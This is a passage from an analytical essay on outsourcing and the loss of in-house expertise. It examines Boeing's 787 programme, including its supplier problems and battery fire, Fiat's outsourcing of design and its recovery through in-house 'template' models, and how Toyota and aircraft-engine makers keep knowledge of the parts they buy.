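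Hart-Smith's argument about skill is closest to the idea of hollowing out. A specification for an outside supplier has to be more complete than one for the firm's own factory, where people can correct omissions without involving lawyers. Hart-Smith asked where the skill to write such specifications would come from once the firm had no production of its own to learn from. If he was right, even the lowest skill on Fine and Whitney's ladder depends on production experience. The carmaker Fiat did lose the ability to specify some of its parts, but Hart-Smith gave no example of a bad specification at Douglas that he traced to lost experience.

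### When Hart-Smith would outsource

Hart-Smith thought Boeing should outsource some work. He approved of buying jet engines from a few specialist firms, which had economies of scale, competed with one another and kept enough experts together to sustain their skills. He also favoured outsourcing when a supplier had better machines with spare capacity. An expensive automated machine may be worth buying only if several customers share it. Its main benefit, he said, is precision, because accurate parts save a great deal of work in final assembly. But he would never outsource to take advantage of temporarily low wages.

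Airbus, the European aircraft maker, met some of these conditions. A few workshops made small machined parts for all its aircraft on the Continent, which kept their machines busy. All its horizontal tails came from one site in Spain. But Hart-Smith thought that, to satisfy national pride, Airbus had too many factories assembling fuselage sections.

He insisted that engineers must design an aircraft to suit the way its makers divide the work. A British plant at Bristol once decided to take on more work by assembling the outer part of a wing before shipping it. The wing was tapered, so the outer part couldn't slide inside the inner one. Boeing did better with the 737. Its plant in Wichita, Kansas, used to send each fuselage to Seattle in three sections, which never lined up properly. For a later version, Boeing had Wichita complete the whole fuselage and changed the design so that workers could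 adjust the fit with separate upper and lower panels.

Hart-Smith recommended keeping enough production in-house to pay for new aircraft and to train the engineers who would design them. A firm with spare factory capacity should look for other work to fill it. Douglas had done this during a downturn in the 1970s, when its Santa Monica plant took on outside jobs that only aerospace workers could do. The only overhead it added to each job's direct costs was for the man who found the work and his secretary, because it would have had to pay the rest anyway.

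### What Boeing outsourced on the 787

Employees emailed Hart-Smith's paper around Boeing and put it on factory noticeboards. The Seattle Times' 2003 *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* reported that the engineers and managers who first heard the paper had received it well. Wall Street largely dismissed it, and one analyst called it "more of a rant than anything."

Boeing was then planning the aircraft that became the 787. Its executives told the newspaper that they wanted the best technology from around the world and a much lower development cost. They also had a commercial reason to outsource, because 70% of Boeing's products went to foreign customers, some of whom asked for a share of the work as a condition of buying. Dan Becker, a Boeing vice president, said the company would protect its ability to be the integrator. Hewlett-Packard's managers had expressed similar confidence about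 their small disk drive.

Others doubted that this ability would survive. The University at Buffalo's *U.S. Aerospace Sector Outsources its Own Innovations to Potential Foreign Competitors* (2004) describes a study by two geographers, David Pritchard and Alan Macpherson, who argued that Boeing was trading its technical knowledge for financial support from foreign governments. They pointed out that Japanese firms would build the whole wing, a first for an American airliner.

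The share of work that Boeing outsourced may not have risen much. In 2003 it already outsourced about 64% of the work on its aircraft by value, and engines accounted for half of that. *Boeing's Behavior in a Liberalized Marketplace* (Mseitif, 2014), a master's thesis on the 787, gives a figure of 70%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The kind of work Boeing outsourced changed much more. Boeing had previously given its suppliers detailed blueprints, but on the 787 it gave them less detailed specifications and had them draw their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' 2011 article *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. American laptop brands had made the same change. The engineers' union put the 787's foreign-made content at 30%, compared with just over 5% for the 747.

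About fifty partners in eleven countries were to deliver complete sections of the aircraft, which Boeing planned to join in three days at its factory in Everett, near Seattle. Boeing had promised to protect its ability to integrate, but it outsourced some of the joining too. In 2004 the Italian firm Alenia and the American firm Vought founded Global Aeronautica to join four fuselage sections before a cargo plane took them to Everett, as SupplyChainBrain reported.

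### What went wrong

Some of the 787's parts didn't fit together, and some suppliers couldn't make enough parts. Mike Bair, a former head of the 787 programme, said in 2007 that some suppliers had subcontracted their engineering, which made it harder for Boeing to supervise. An analysis by Airbus, which as Boeing's rival was not a neutral source, found that at least one major supplier had no engineering department when it won its contract.

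Boeing also received sections that suppliers hadn't finished. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the aircraft jointly with Boeing after a series of faults in service. Its *Boeing 787–8 Design, Certification, and Manufacturing Systems Review* (2014) describes suppliers who were still learning new processes when Boeing sent them late engineering changes. They fell behind, and workers at the final assembly plant had to finish jobs that Boeing had paid others to do. The reviewers thought Boeing had stepped in too late.

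The first 787 reached an airline in September 2011, about three years late. Analysts had expected development to cost $5.8 billion, but according to Mseitif it cost more than $15 billion. Although the delay and extra cost hurt Boeing, it didn't lose its customers, and the 787 sold faster than any aircraft before it.

The joint review also found that in some cases Boeing's complete requirements never reached the suppliers' own subcontractors. In other cases, nobody had established which supplier was responsible for meeting a requirement. One supplier of an electrical panel thought an industry design standard was optional and didn't follow it, and the panel's circuit boards short-circuited. The supplier believed it had met the requirements.

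A similar mistake occurred with the fuel tank doors. Some positions on the wing needed a door that could withstand an impact, and the original design made it impossible to fit the weaker type there. While improving the doors, engineers removed the feature that kept the two types from being interchangeable. Its purpose was obvious only to someone with architectural knowledge of the aircraft.

### The battery fire

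On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 that Japan Airlines had received less than three weeks earlier. The aircraft was parked at Boston's airport, and the passengers and crew had already left. One firefighter suffered minor injuries. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed during a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded the American 787 fleet.

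Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would release gas or liquid, a failure known as venting, about once in 10 million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would be about one in 74,000.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight lithium-ion cells. The cell overheated, which made the other seven overheat too. Boeing was responsible for integrating and certifying the electrical system. It had hired the French firm Thales to design the part of the system that contained the battery, and Thales had hired the Japanese firm GS Yuasa to develop and make the battery. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) shows how little each organisation knew about the work further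 down the chain.

| Organisation | Responsibility | Checks before the fire |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Certifying the aircraft and overseeing Boeing | Did not audit GS Yuasa |
| Boeing | Integrating and certifying the electrical system | Relied on Thales to audit GS Yuasa |
| Thales | Designing the subsystem that contained the battery | Audited GS Yuasa twice but missed the risk of defects in the cells |
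| GS Yuasa | Designing and making the battery | Scanned finished cells at too low a resolution to see many defects |

After the fire, investigators visited GS Yuasa's factory. Workers there wound each cell's layers around a cylinder and then flattened them by hand, which could leave wrinkles. Manufacturers usually wind this type of cell on a flat form. Workers also welded near open cells without a shield to keep out metal particles. Both wrinkles and particles can cause short circuits. GS Yuasa scanned the finished cells, but the scans didn't show the individual layers, and the company told investigators it hadn't known that debris might not be visible in them.

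Thales had audited the factory in June 2011 and September 2012, and GS Yuasa had dealt with every problem that Thales found. None of those problems concerned wrinkles or debris, because Thales did not realise that the process could produce these defects. More audits by equally uninformed inspectors might not have helped. Checking a supplier requires some of the supplier's knowledge, as Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity would predict.

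Boeing's engineers made a more basic mistake by assuming that a short circuit would make a single cell vent without causing a fire. They did not justify this assumption in the safety assessment, and neither Boeing's reviewers nor the FAA's noticed the omission. GS Yuasa had tested a battery that differed from the final design, and had not tested it under the most severe conditions. The NTSB concluded that the fire happened because Boeing did not require a design that would limit the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA did not notice this.

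However, a better specification would not have been enough. Boeing had required the battery's terminal connections to be held together under compression, but the riveted joints had no spring or similar device to do this. When investigators tested another 787 battery at its heaviest load, one cell reached 315°F near such a joint, above the battery's maximum approved temperature of 158°F. The battery had still passed Boeing's acceptance and quality checks.

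The battery case is good evidence that oversight can weaken as work passes through several firms, but it doesn't show that Boeing had lost an ability. Large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners, and there is no sign that Boeing had ever made such cells. By April 2013 Boeing had redesigned the battery and its installation, adding a steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, and the FAA allowed modified aircraft to fly again.

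### Buying the work back

Boeing had begun to take back control well before the battery fire. *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (Kotha and Srikanth, 2013) describes four measures. Boeing placed some of its own people alongside its partners' staff, set up a central support centre for integration, took over some of the suppliers' work, and used its bargaining power to make partners change how they operated. These measures were meant to show Boeing what its partners were doing and who knew what, and to give the partners a reason to be more open.

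Boeing sometimes took over work by buying the factory that did it. In 2009 it spent about $1 billion in cash and credit on Vought's plant in South Carolina, which made rear fuselage sections and had contributed to the delays. It also bought Vought's and Alenia's shares in Global Aeronautica. Hart-Smith had predicted that Boeing would end up buying suppliers that got into serious trouble. Jim Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, admitted in 2011 that the company had spent far more on the recovery than it would have by keeping key technologies closer to home. He said Boeing now recognised that it had to know how to do every major system better than its suppliers did.

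Boeing's largest repurchase was Spirit AeroSystems, the business investors formed when they bought Boeing's Wichita plant in 2005. Spirit continued to make most of the 737's fuselage and also made the nose section of the 787. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Later that year, after further problems with the quality of Spirit's fuselages, Boeing agreed to buy the company for $4.7 billion in shares, or $8.3 billion including debt. It completed the purchase in December 2025, while Airbus took over several Spirit plants that made parts for Airbus aircraft.

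By selling its Wichita plant, Boeing removed a large factory from its assets, as managers judged on return on net assets have reason to do. But Boeing sold the plant in a single transaction, and the plant kept making Boeing's fuselages under its new owner, so the skills were still there when Boeing bought the business back. A firm can't recover its abilities this way if its former plant has closed.

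Boeing was also to blame for the missing panel. Spirit had delivered the fuselage to Boeing's factory near Seattle with faulty rivets, and Boeing's workers opened the panel so that Spirit's staff could repair them. Boeing's workers then closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

### How much was due to outsourcing

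Peter Klein, an economist who studies how firms organise their work, disputed the usual account of the 787. In *Does Boeing Have an Outsourcing Problem?* (2013), he argued that firms struggle to control their own divisions as well as their subcontractors, so Boeing might have had the same problems if it had built the aircraft itself. Boeing's experience in South Carolina supports this. In February 2014, more than four years after Boeing bought its plant there, machinists in Everett were still receiving fuselages from the plant with missing wiring and hydraulic lines.

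The joint FAA and Boeing review also found that the outsourcing model hadn't directly caused the faults it examined in the aircraft's systems. The reviewers attributed those faults to communication and coordination problems that are ordinary in any large aircraft programme. In its first months of service, the 787 was about as reliable as earlier Boeing models had been. Only the 747-400 had a noticeably worse start, and the 747 had far less foreign content than the 787.

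The review may deserve less weight because seven of its thirteen members worked for Boeing and the team left the battery to the accident investigators. Its distinction between outsourcing and poor communication is also hard to maintain when a requirement doesn't get from a supplier to its subcontractor. The same requirement could have been lost between two Boeing departments, but on the 787 it had to pass through many more companies. Michael Pecht's team was much more critical. Its study, summarised in the University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026), concluded that the integrator model itself led to failures of oversight that compromised safety and production.

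The contracts may have caused delays even if no one lacked knowledge. In a comment on Klein's article, Steve Postrel suggested that Boeing had spread the programme's risks so widely among its partners that each bore little of the cost of its own failures. Suppose a week's delay costs fifty partners a total of 50, shared equally. The partner responsible loses only 1, so it has no reason to spend 2 to prevent the delay, although the group would gain 48. A firm with excellent engineers could have the same problem if it wrote its contracts badly.

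Boeing was also trying several new things at once. The 787 had a fuselage and wings of carbon-fibre composite and used electricity for tasks that earlier airliners had performed with air from the engines. Writing from experience on the programme, Ayubi (2011) describes a "radically different business model" on top of the usual pressures of cost, schedule and quality in *Advanced Skills Required for Engineering Leaders in Global Product Development*. Christopher Tang, who co-wrote a 2009 study of the 787's supply chain with Joshua Zimmerman, told SupplyChainBrain that Boeing had copied Toyota's tiered supplier structure, which Toyota had spent fifty years improving. Many of Boeing's suppliers were also making their parts for the first time. Even a company that had outsourced nothing would probably have struggled with so much new technology.

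The 787 therefore fits the pattern of hollowing out only in part. Boeing had increased the foreign content of its aircraft since the late 1970s, but handing over the detailed design of whole sections was a large jump. It expected clear savings and suffered enormous costs, many of which came from work it had given to unprepared suppliers. The part of the pattern with the weakest evidence is the loss of ability. Boeing sent large numbers of its own staff to help struggling suppliers, which suggests that it still employed people who knew how to do the work. Its main failure was misjudging how much of that knowledge the new arrangement would require.

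Some of those people had worked on earlier aircraft for which Boeing did more of the detailed design itself. Hart-Smith worried about the engineers who would come after them, who would have less production to learn from. The next airliners Boeing developed, the 737 MAX and the 777X, were new versions of older designs, so they provide little evidence of whether a later generation could design an airliner from scratch.

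## Fiat: suppliers designed most of the car, and the firm had to relearn

By the late 1990s, suppliers were designing most of each new Fiat, so the Italian carmaker already had many engineers of the kind Hart-Smith worried about. The business scholars Francesco Zirpoli and Markus Becker studied the company during this period and as it tried to recover. Between 1997 and 2008 they held 79 interviews, totalling about 145 hours, at Fiat, its two research centres and 16 of its suppliers.

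The evidence on Fiat is better than the evidence on Dell or Boeing. Zirpoli and Becker heard from both Fiat and the suppliers it worked with, and they began their research while Fiat's managers still expected the strategy to succeed.

### From joint design to whole systems

In the late 1980s Fiat did more of its own work than almost any other European carmaker. Whitford and Zirpoli (2009) report in *The (vertical) network firm as a political coalition* that Fiat designed about 70% of the value of its cars itself. By the mid-1990s suppliers were designing about 70%.

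MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* describes how Fiat, under the pseudonym "Alpha", outsourced design in steps. Fiat started with more than 3,000 direct suppliers, most of them small firms that made parts and did little design. In the early 1990s it gave them more of the design and engineering. By the middle of the decade it was outsourcing the design of complete systems, such as dashboards, seats and safety systems. From 1996 it also brought suppliers into projects earlier and gave them more responsibility. By the end of the 1990s, according to Zirpoli and Becker, suppliers engineered up to 85% of the value of a new model's components. This figure may overstate how much knowledge left the group, since it seems to include suppliers that Fiat owned, such as Magneti Marelli, which had some expertise in electronics.

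Fiat wanted to tie up less money in research and development facilities, much as Dell reduces its assets in Christensen's story. It also wanted to use suppliers' knowledge of new technologies, especially electronics. Experts at the time recommended modular products whose parts specialists could develop separately, and Fiat followed that advice. It therefore planned to keep its architectural knowledge and leave most component knowledge to suppliers.

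In 1996 Fiat reorganised its engineers around this plan. It divided the car into 105 systems and set up a unit to develop components that several models could share. A manager described the result as "a sort of relay race": the component unit developed a system first, and the team developing a new car then only had to fit it in. But in about 85% of cases the component unit relied on suppliers to develop the system.

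Becker and Zirpoli argued in 2003 that this would make Fiat's problem worse. Dividing a complicated job into smaller ones makes it easier to manage at first. But when those go to outside specialists, fewer people in the company understand the parts, so the next job looks even more suitable for outsourcing. They warned that Fiat was in danger of hollowing out its knowledge. Fiat was already in financial trouble, but they published the warning two years before the company found its remedy, so they weren't fitting an explanation to a known recovery.

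### Why the car was hard to divide

Fiat had treated the car's parts as more independent than they were, and electronics was making them more interdependent every year. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) gives the example of the engine and exhaust. Engineers used to design the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust one after another. A supplier could develop the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust gases, without knowing much about the rest. Then carmakers added oxygen sensors in the exhaust, and software used their readings to adjust the fuel going into the engine. The engine and the exhaust now affected each other, so an engineer had to understand the whole loop to improve any part of it.

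Fiat was outsourcing electronics because it was unfamiliar, at the same time as electronics was tying the other parts of the car together.

Zirpoli and Becker distinguish between making parts fit together and making the whole car perform well. Standard connections can make parts fit. If a carmaker and its supplier agree on the position of the bolts, the seat will attach to the floor. But passenger safety depends on how the seats, belts, airbags, chassis and even the size of the bonnet work together. If a prototype does badly in a crash test, someone has to decide whether to change the airbag, the seat or the chassis, and each change may affect comfort, weight or cost. No supplier of a single system can make that decision, and the carmaker can make it well only if its engineers know roughly what each change would involve.

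Fiat's director of vehicle concept and integration said in 2006 that the company had been naive about this. The car could fall short even if every system met its own targets. An engineer who had never designed a system would also struggle to see how it interacted with the others.

### From vague specifications to late cars

About 3,200 people worked on Fiat's new-car projects. Those on the project teams mostly managed suppliers and, according to Becker and Zirpoli, had only a vague idea of how to design many of the components they had to combine. Suppliers' engineers worked in the same teams, but sharing an office teaches people little if they spend their time on schedules and never have a serious technical discussion. An engineer at one supplier said that people who had never designed a complex component could not "really control what we do".

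Because of this loss, Fiat's engineers wrote vague and incomplete specifications at the start of a project. A supplier designed a system to match, and the omissions came to light later, when the system had to work with the rest of the car. The supplier then had to redesign it and negotiate with Fiat over who would pay, which added cost and delay. In other cases, Fiat asked and paid for better performance than the car needed.

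Fiat also found it harder to judge prices. Whitford and Zirpoli report that its purchasing staff feared large suppliers would coordinate their bids and hide costs inside systems that Fiat no longer understood well.

Fiat's engineers had lost part of the ability to write a proper specification, according to people at both Fiat and its suppliers. That skill is near the bottom of Fine and Whitney's ladder of skills. This kind of evidence was missing for Dell and weak for Boeing. The interviews also link the loss to a particular kind of harm.

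But anyone who judged Fiat's engineering by driving its cars could have missed the harm, because Fiat had usually fixed the performance problems by the time a model went on sale. Becker and Zirpoli even call the products successful. The harm made projects longer and more expensive, and it was a major reason the cars had trouble breaking even.

Fiat's research centres still employed people with detailed knowledge of the outsourced systems, but this knowledge didn't reach the teams that dealt with suppliers every day. Keeping a few experts in a central laboratory may therefore protect a company less than it expects. Di Minin, Frattini and Piccaluga (2010), however, argue in *Fiat Open Innovation in a Downturn 1993 2003* that the reorganisation of the main research centre in the early 1990s let Fiat maintain and strengthen its own research through the industry's downturn, including work on fuel-efficient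 engines. Zirpoli and Becker reply that the centre became less and less important to product development during the decade. Both could be right, since a centre can do good research on engines while project teams forget how to specify a dashboard.

### The fight between engineers and buyers

Whitford and Zirpoli offer a more political explanation of Fiat's troubles, based on 36 interviews at Fiat and 63 at its suppliers. Engineers had supported modular design because they hoped to work closely with the world's best parts makers, while purchasing staff had supported it because they hoped to make suppliers compete on price.

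The purchasing staff usually won. When a large supplier got the contract for a system, Fiat often told it to buy certain components from small Italian firms that depended on Fiat and would keep their prices low. This controlled costs in the short run but made the large suppliers less willing to invest in Fiat's plans. A related problem was that the component unit couldn't promise suppliers any business. One of its engineers said the unit sometimes spent years on a solution that no car ended up using.

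If this account is right, Fiat would have had some of the same delays even with engineers who knew every part of the car. The account doesn't replace the explanation from lost knowledge. Zirpoli helped write both, and the purchasing staff feared hidden costs partly because Fiat had cut so many technical staff. But it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from lost knowledge and how much from bad incentives, a problem that also arose with Boeing's contracts.

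### Deciding what to relearn

By the early 2000s Fiat was losing market share and had too few new models. An alliance with General Motors failed, and in 2004 Fiat nearly went bankrupt (Zirpoli, 2016, *The Network Firm as a Political Coalition*). Fiat couldn't adopt the obvious remedy of taking back the lost design work. A manager told the researchers, "We had two problems, however, no money and no time." Copying Toyota, which had kept its knowledge of components all along, would have meant paying for far more engineers.

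Fiat found a cheaper approach in 2005, after appointing a new chief executive and a new chief technology officer. It began by asking how much each component affected what customers care about most in a car, such as comfort or handling, and how strongly it interacted with the rest of the car. The answers determined who would design each component.

| | Small effect on what customers value | Large effect on what customers value |
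|---|---|---|
| **Few interactions with the rest of the car** | Supplier designs it from a broad specification (air conditioning) | Supplier designs it from a very detailed specification (brakes) |
| **Many interactions with the rest of the car** | Fiat and the supplier design it together, and the supplier has the specialist knowledge (safety system) | Fiat designs it (suspension and handling) |

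The table does not include cost. Fiat had previously decided mainly by comparing costs and looking at technical connections, but the new rule made it consider which abilities it needed to keep.

The answers can differ by type of car. Fiat always designed the suspension for a new sports car, but not for a small, fuel-efficient car, because people buy sports cars for the way they drive. Some of the examples are debatable. Zirpoli and Becker list safety among the things customers valued most, yet the safety system appears in the column for small effects. Their papers also give conflicting accounts of whether Fiat had ever stopped designing suspensions, so Fiat may have kept this ability rather than relearned it.

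The rule was not enough by itself. Brakes needed a very detailed specification, and Fiat had become bad at writing specifications. It also had too few engineers to design all the components in the bottom right-hand cell for every new car.

### Designing one car in each family

Fiat's solution was to divide the work differently on different projects. In each market segment, such as small cars or sports cars, it chose one model as a "template" and took responsibility for designing all of that car's most important systems. Suppliers then did most of the design for the segment's other models, called derivatives, by following the template's solutions. An outside engineering firm could even develop a whole derivative.

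To see why this helps, suppose a carmaker is developing five models, each with ten important systems, and its engineers have time for only ten of the fifty design jobs. Under the old arrangement, they design the same two systems for all five models. They get a lot of practice at those two and none at the other eight. Ten systems form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and the engineers have designed both systems in only one pair. Under the new arrangement, they design all ten systems for one model and leave the other four models to suppliers, which gives them experience of all ten systems and all 45 pairs.

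In both arrangements, the carmaker outsources 80% of the design and needs the same number of engineers. The percentage alone doesn't show how the arrangements differ.

The example assumes that designing a system once teaches an engineer enough. Engineers practised each of their two systems five times under the old arrangement, but practise each system only once under the new one. Zirpoli and Becker think occasional practice can be enough, but they don't measure how quickly the skill fades, which would matter just as much to anyone hoping to keep a skill by occasionally working without AI. The interval at Fiat could be long, since Zirpoli and Becker say that in the medium-sized car segment about ten years passed before one template replaced another. Many engineers would have changed jobs by then, unless they moved between segments and worked on other templates in the meantime.

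In their 2003 paper, Becker and Zirpoli had suggested that carmakers maintain their knowledge through practice runs or "shadow engineering", in which a firm's own engineers work on the same problem as the supplier. Fiat's templates went further because they were real cars that the firm had to finish and sell. Its engineers had to make the systems work together and deal with the results. A note to the MIT Sloan Management Review article suggests that shadow engineering may not be enough, because people need to understand knowledge deeply to combine it, and they don't gain that understanding by watching others.

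Suppliers still took part in the template projects. Fiat worked closely with selected firms on new technology and hired engineers who could learn from them. It also introduced a new type of contract that paid suppliers to teach it specific things. Fiat worked less closely with suppliers on derivatives. They had full responsibility for fitting their systems into the car, but had to use Fiat's established solutions rather than invent new ones. They also had a finished car to copy, which made Fiat's requirements much clearer than a document could.

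With a template, Fiat's engineers could reuse the principle of a design as well as its parts. For example, they could keep the shape of a door-closing mechanism but change its size when the original part wouldn't fit. By contrast, the "platform" on which many carmakers build several models is a set of shared parts, usually including the floor and suspension.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Fiat has to hand its best solutions to outside firms, which might copy them for others. It needs engineering firms that can develop a whole car, and there may be few. The solutions in a template also stay fixed until the next template, so the derivatives can become outdated. Reusing a design for several years works better for cars than for laptops, because a laptop design that old would not sell. Fiat could also spread the expense of a template over several models. A firm that makes only one product has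 no derivatives to outsource.

### How far the results support the method

Fiat cut development time on some projects from 26 months to 18 or even 15. The Bravo, a medium-sized family car, took 18 months, eight fewer than the Stilo it replaced. Becker and Zirpoli add that Fiat's engineers now wrote better specifications, which gave the company more control over what it paid. CNN Money's *The turn around at Fiat* (2007) reported that the car business was profitable for the first time since 2000.

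Several other changes could have produced these results. Zirpoli and Becker say that Fiat recovered without taking design work back, but their 2011 paper reports that it hired people with the missing skills, moved staff between its research centres and its engineering department, and cut the outsourced share of design for new systems from 85% to about 50%. Fiat may have regained much of its ability by doing more of the work itself, with the templates helping it make good use of a limited number of engineers.

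Fiat also started to share parts between its brands. Before 2004, Fiat, Alfa Romeo and Lancia engineered their cars separately. The Stilo and a similar Alfa Romeo had no components in common, according to CNN Money (2007), and only two of Fiat's 19 platforms used the same heating and air-conditioning systems. Harold Wester, the new head of engineering, planned to build most of the cars on four platforms by 2010. Developing one air-conditioning system for many cars saves time and money even if nobody learns anything. Templates encouraged this kind of sharing, so the benefits of sharing are hard to separate from the benefits of learning.

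Computer simulation helped too. Over about ten years, Fiat reduced the number of prototypes it built for a new vehicle from 215 to 24. Becker and Zirpoli say that simulation worked well for derivatives because engineers had already tested the same systems thoroughly on the template. But simulation was improving throughout the industry, so a carmaker without templates would also have needed fewer prototypes.

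The figures on development spending come from a presentation Fiat gave to investors, whom it wanted to impress. Some of the most favourable descriptions of the templates come from the chief technology officer, who was responsible for product development. Fiat is also only one company, and there is no similar carmaker to compare it with that went through the same crisis and tried something else.

The Bravo is also a poor test of the method. Zirpoli and Becker describe the Stilo as the template for the Bravo and a related car, the Lancia Delta. But the Stilo went on sale in 2001, when Fiat was still outsourcing most of its design, and the template system dates from 2005, so Fiat can't have developed the Stilo under that system. It may have decided later to use the existing car as a starting point, which would explain why the Bravo took less time. In that case the eight months show the benefit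 of reusing a known design, but are little evidence of what engineers learn by designing all the main systems themselves. Even with a true template, a derivative should be quicker to develop than the car it is based on.

The Alfa Romeo Giulietta would be a better test. It replaced the Stilo as the template in this segment and was the basis for the Dodge Dart, a car for Fiat's American partner Chrysler. Zirpoli and Becker report that the Giulietta cost more to develop than the cars derived from the Stilo, as one would expect when a company does the difficult work again. They say the Dart was about as quick to develop as the Bravo, but give no development time for the Giulietta. Their interviews ended in 2008, before the Giulietta went on sale, so they couldn't ask its engineers whether designing it had helped them write better specifications for the Dart.

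## Toyota and the aircraft-engine makers: buying parts while keeping the knowledge

Fiat designed only one car in each family in-house because it couldn't afford enough engineers to understand every part it bought. Toyota and the makers of jet engines for airliners had kept such engineers all along. These firms bought a great deal from suppliers without losing their own abilities, so their experience may show how to prevent that loss and how much doing so costs.

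### What Toyota made, designed and bought

In the mid-1990s the most successful Japanese carmakers designed and made as little as 30% of the components in their cars, according to Fine and Whitney. Chrysler's share was about the same, while General Motors' was 70%. For each major part, Toyota decided separately who should design it and who should make it.

| Part | Who designed it | Who made it |
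|---|---|---|
| Engines | Toyota | Toyota, almost entirely |
| Transmissions | Toyota | Suppliers made 70% |
| Electronics | Suppliers | Suppliers |

Toyota depended on its transmission suppliers only for capacity, but it depended on its electronics suppliers for knowledge, mainly on Nippondenso, an affiliate now called Denso. Depending on suppliers for knowledge is riskiest when the part interacts closely with the rest of the product, as electronics was beginning to do. When Fine and Whitney interviewed people at Toyota in 1994, the company seemed to be building its own expertise in electronics. Fiat faced the same change in technology and outsourced more of its electronics.

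Toyota also adjusted how much design work it gave each supplier. It gave suppliers it trusted a range of goals and let them design the part themselves, while unfamiliar ones received detailed drawings. In several cases Toyota spent 20 years developing a supplier before it could leave that firm most of the design of a single item. It never handed over most of the design of some parts, because they were too hard to separate from the rest of the car.

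Toyota and other large Japanese manufacturers made much of their own factory equipment and wrote much of their own design software, which American carmakers usually bought. Fine and Whitney sum up the Japanese attitude as "You learn by trying, not by buying" and the American one as "Our business is cars, not robots". People they interviewed said that a firm that builds some machines is also better at specifying, pricing and maintaining the machines it buys. Honda also made money by selling new engine-machining equipment, but first used it for a year in Japan and a year in its American plants, which kept competitors about three years behind.

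### What suppliers said about their customers

Fine and Whitney relied largely on anecdotes. Takeishi (2001), in *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, tested their idea by asking whether a carmaker that knows more about a part gets a better one from its supplier. An earlier survey that Takeishi cites suggested that carmakers differ in technical knowledge. About 22% of American suppliers complained that their customers lacked it, compared with 9% of Japanese suppliers and 5% of Toyota's.

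In 1997 nine Japanese suppliers answered Takeishi's questionnaire. Each made one type of component, such as a brake or engine part, for several carmakers. They described one recent project for each major customer, 45 in total. In every project the carmaker set the requirements and the supplier did the detailed engineering, producing on average about three quarters of the drawings.

The person at the supplier who knew the project best, often its chief engineer, rated the finished component on 13 points, including performance, cost, weight and how well it worked with neighbouring parts. The same person rated how much the carmaker's engineers knew compared with the supplier's own, answering fifteen questions about the component itself and three about architectural knowledge. Takeishi then subtracted each supplier's average from its scores to compare customers of the same supplier. Otherwise,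 a carmaker that had merely chosen a good supplier might have seemed to benefit from its own knowledge.

Carmakers that knew more got better components. In Takeishi's 1999 draft of the paper, each extra point on the five-point knowledge scale was associated with about 0.3 points more design quality. With only 45 projects, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6. Components were also better when the carmaker and supplier tackled problems together early, when they visited each other often, and when the carmaker accounted for more of the supplier's sales. Owning shares in the supplier made no clear difference.

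The carmaker's knowledge mattered much more when the supplier was using a technology new to it, with each extra point of knowledge bringing a gain about 1.3 points larger than in other projects. Takeishi concludes that carmakers need mainly architectural knowledge for ordinary projects, and need component knowledge as well for innovative ones. The evidence for that distinction is weak. Across all projects, the estimated effect was 0.17 for architectural knowledge and 0.12 for component knowledge, a gap smaller than the standard error of either estimate. The gap between their extra effects in projects with new technology was also smaller than either standard error.

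The survey has other weaknesses. Nine of the 15 suppliers Takeishi approached agreed to take part, and they chose which projects to describe. The same person rated both the customer's knowledge and the component, so an engineer who had enjoyed a project might have given high marks for both. *Bridging inter‐ and intra‐firm boundaries* (Takeishi, 2001) used the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. Takeishi's interviews with more than 100 managers and engineers do suggest how ignorance could cause harm. A sales manager at one supplier described a carmaker that couldn't evaluate the newest version of a component, and so always installed it later than its leading competitors.

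Suppliers in a second survey, in 1999, rated how much their main customer knew about a component, from 1 (not very much) to 5 (very much).

| Who developed the component | Number of answers | Carmaker's component knowledge | Carmaker's architectural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | 16 | 4.24 | 4.22 |
| Carmaker did the basic design, supplier the details | 128 | 3.61 | 3.89 |
| Supplier | 6 | 2.71 | 3.09 |

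In this survey, carmakers that left more of the design to suppliers scored lower on knowledge of both the components and the whole car. Hewlett-Packard's managers had assumed they could do without the first kind of knowledge and keep the second. But the survey covers a single point in time, so carmakers may have outsourced the parts they already understood least, and the bottom row is based on six answers. An engineer at one carmaker did describe a decline over time. For a few years after the company shifted design work to suppliers, it got some very good designs. Then its own engineers' knowledge faded, and the designs stopped improving as expected.

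### Why engine makers study parts they don't make

*Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) gives two reasons why firms keep knowledge about parts they buy from others. The technologies in a complicated product advance at different speeds, and a change in one part can affect others in ways nobody predicted. The paper's main example is the control system of an aircraft engine.

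Engine controls used to be hydromechanical, with fluid pressure and moving parts regulating the fuel, but engine makers then moved to digital electronics. A modern control computer continually adjusts the engine using the pilot's inputs and sensor readings of temperature, pressure, fuel flow and air density (BAE Systems, *What is FADEC*). But the external gearbox still relied on fairly stable mechanical technology. *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) describes it as a self-contained unit that specialist suppliers design and make.

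Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers deepened their knowledge of the components inside the control system, including those they bought, instead of leaving the new electronics to specialists and concentrating on how the system fitted into the engine. They needed this knowledge to specify, assess, test and integrate the components, and to benefit from rapid progress in electronics.

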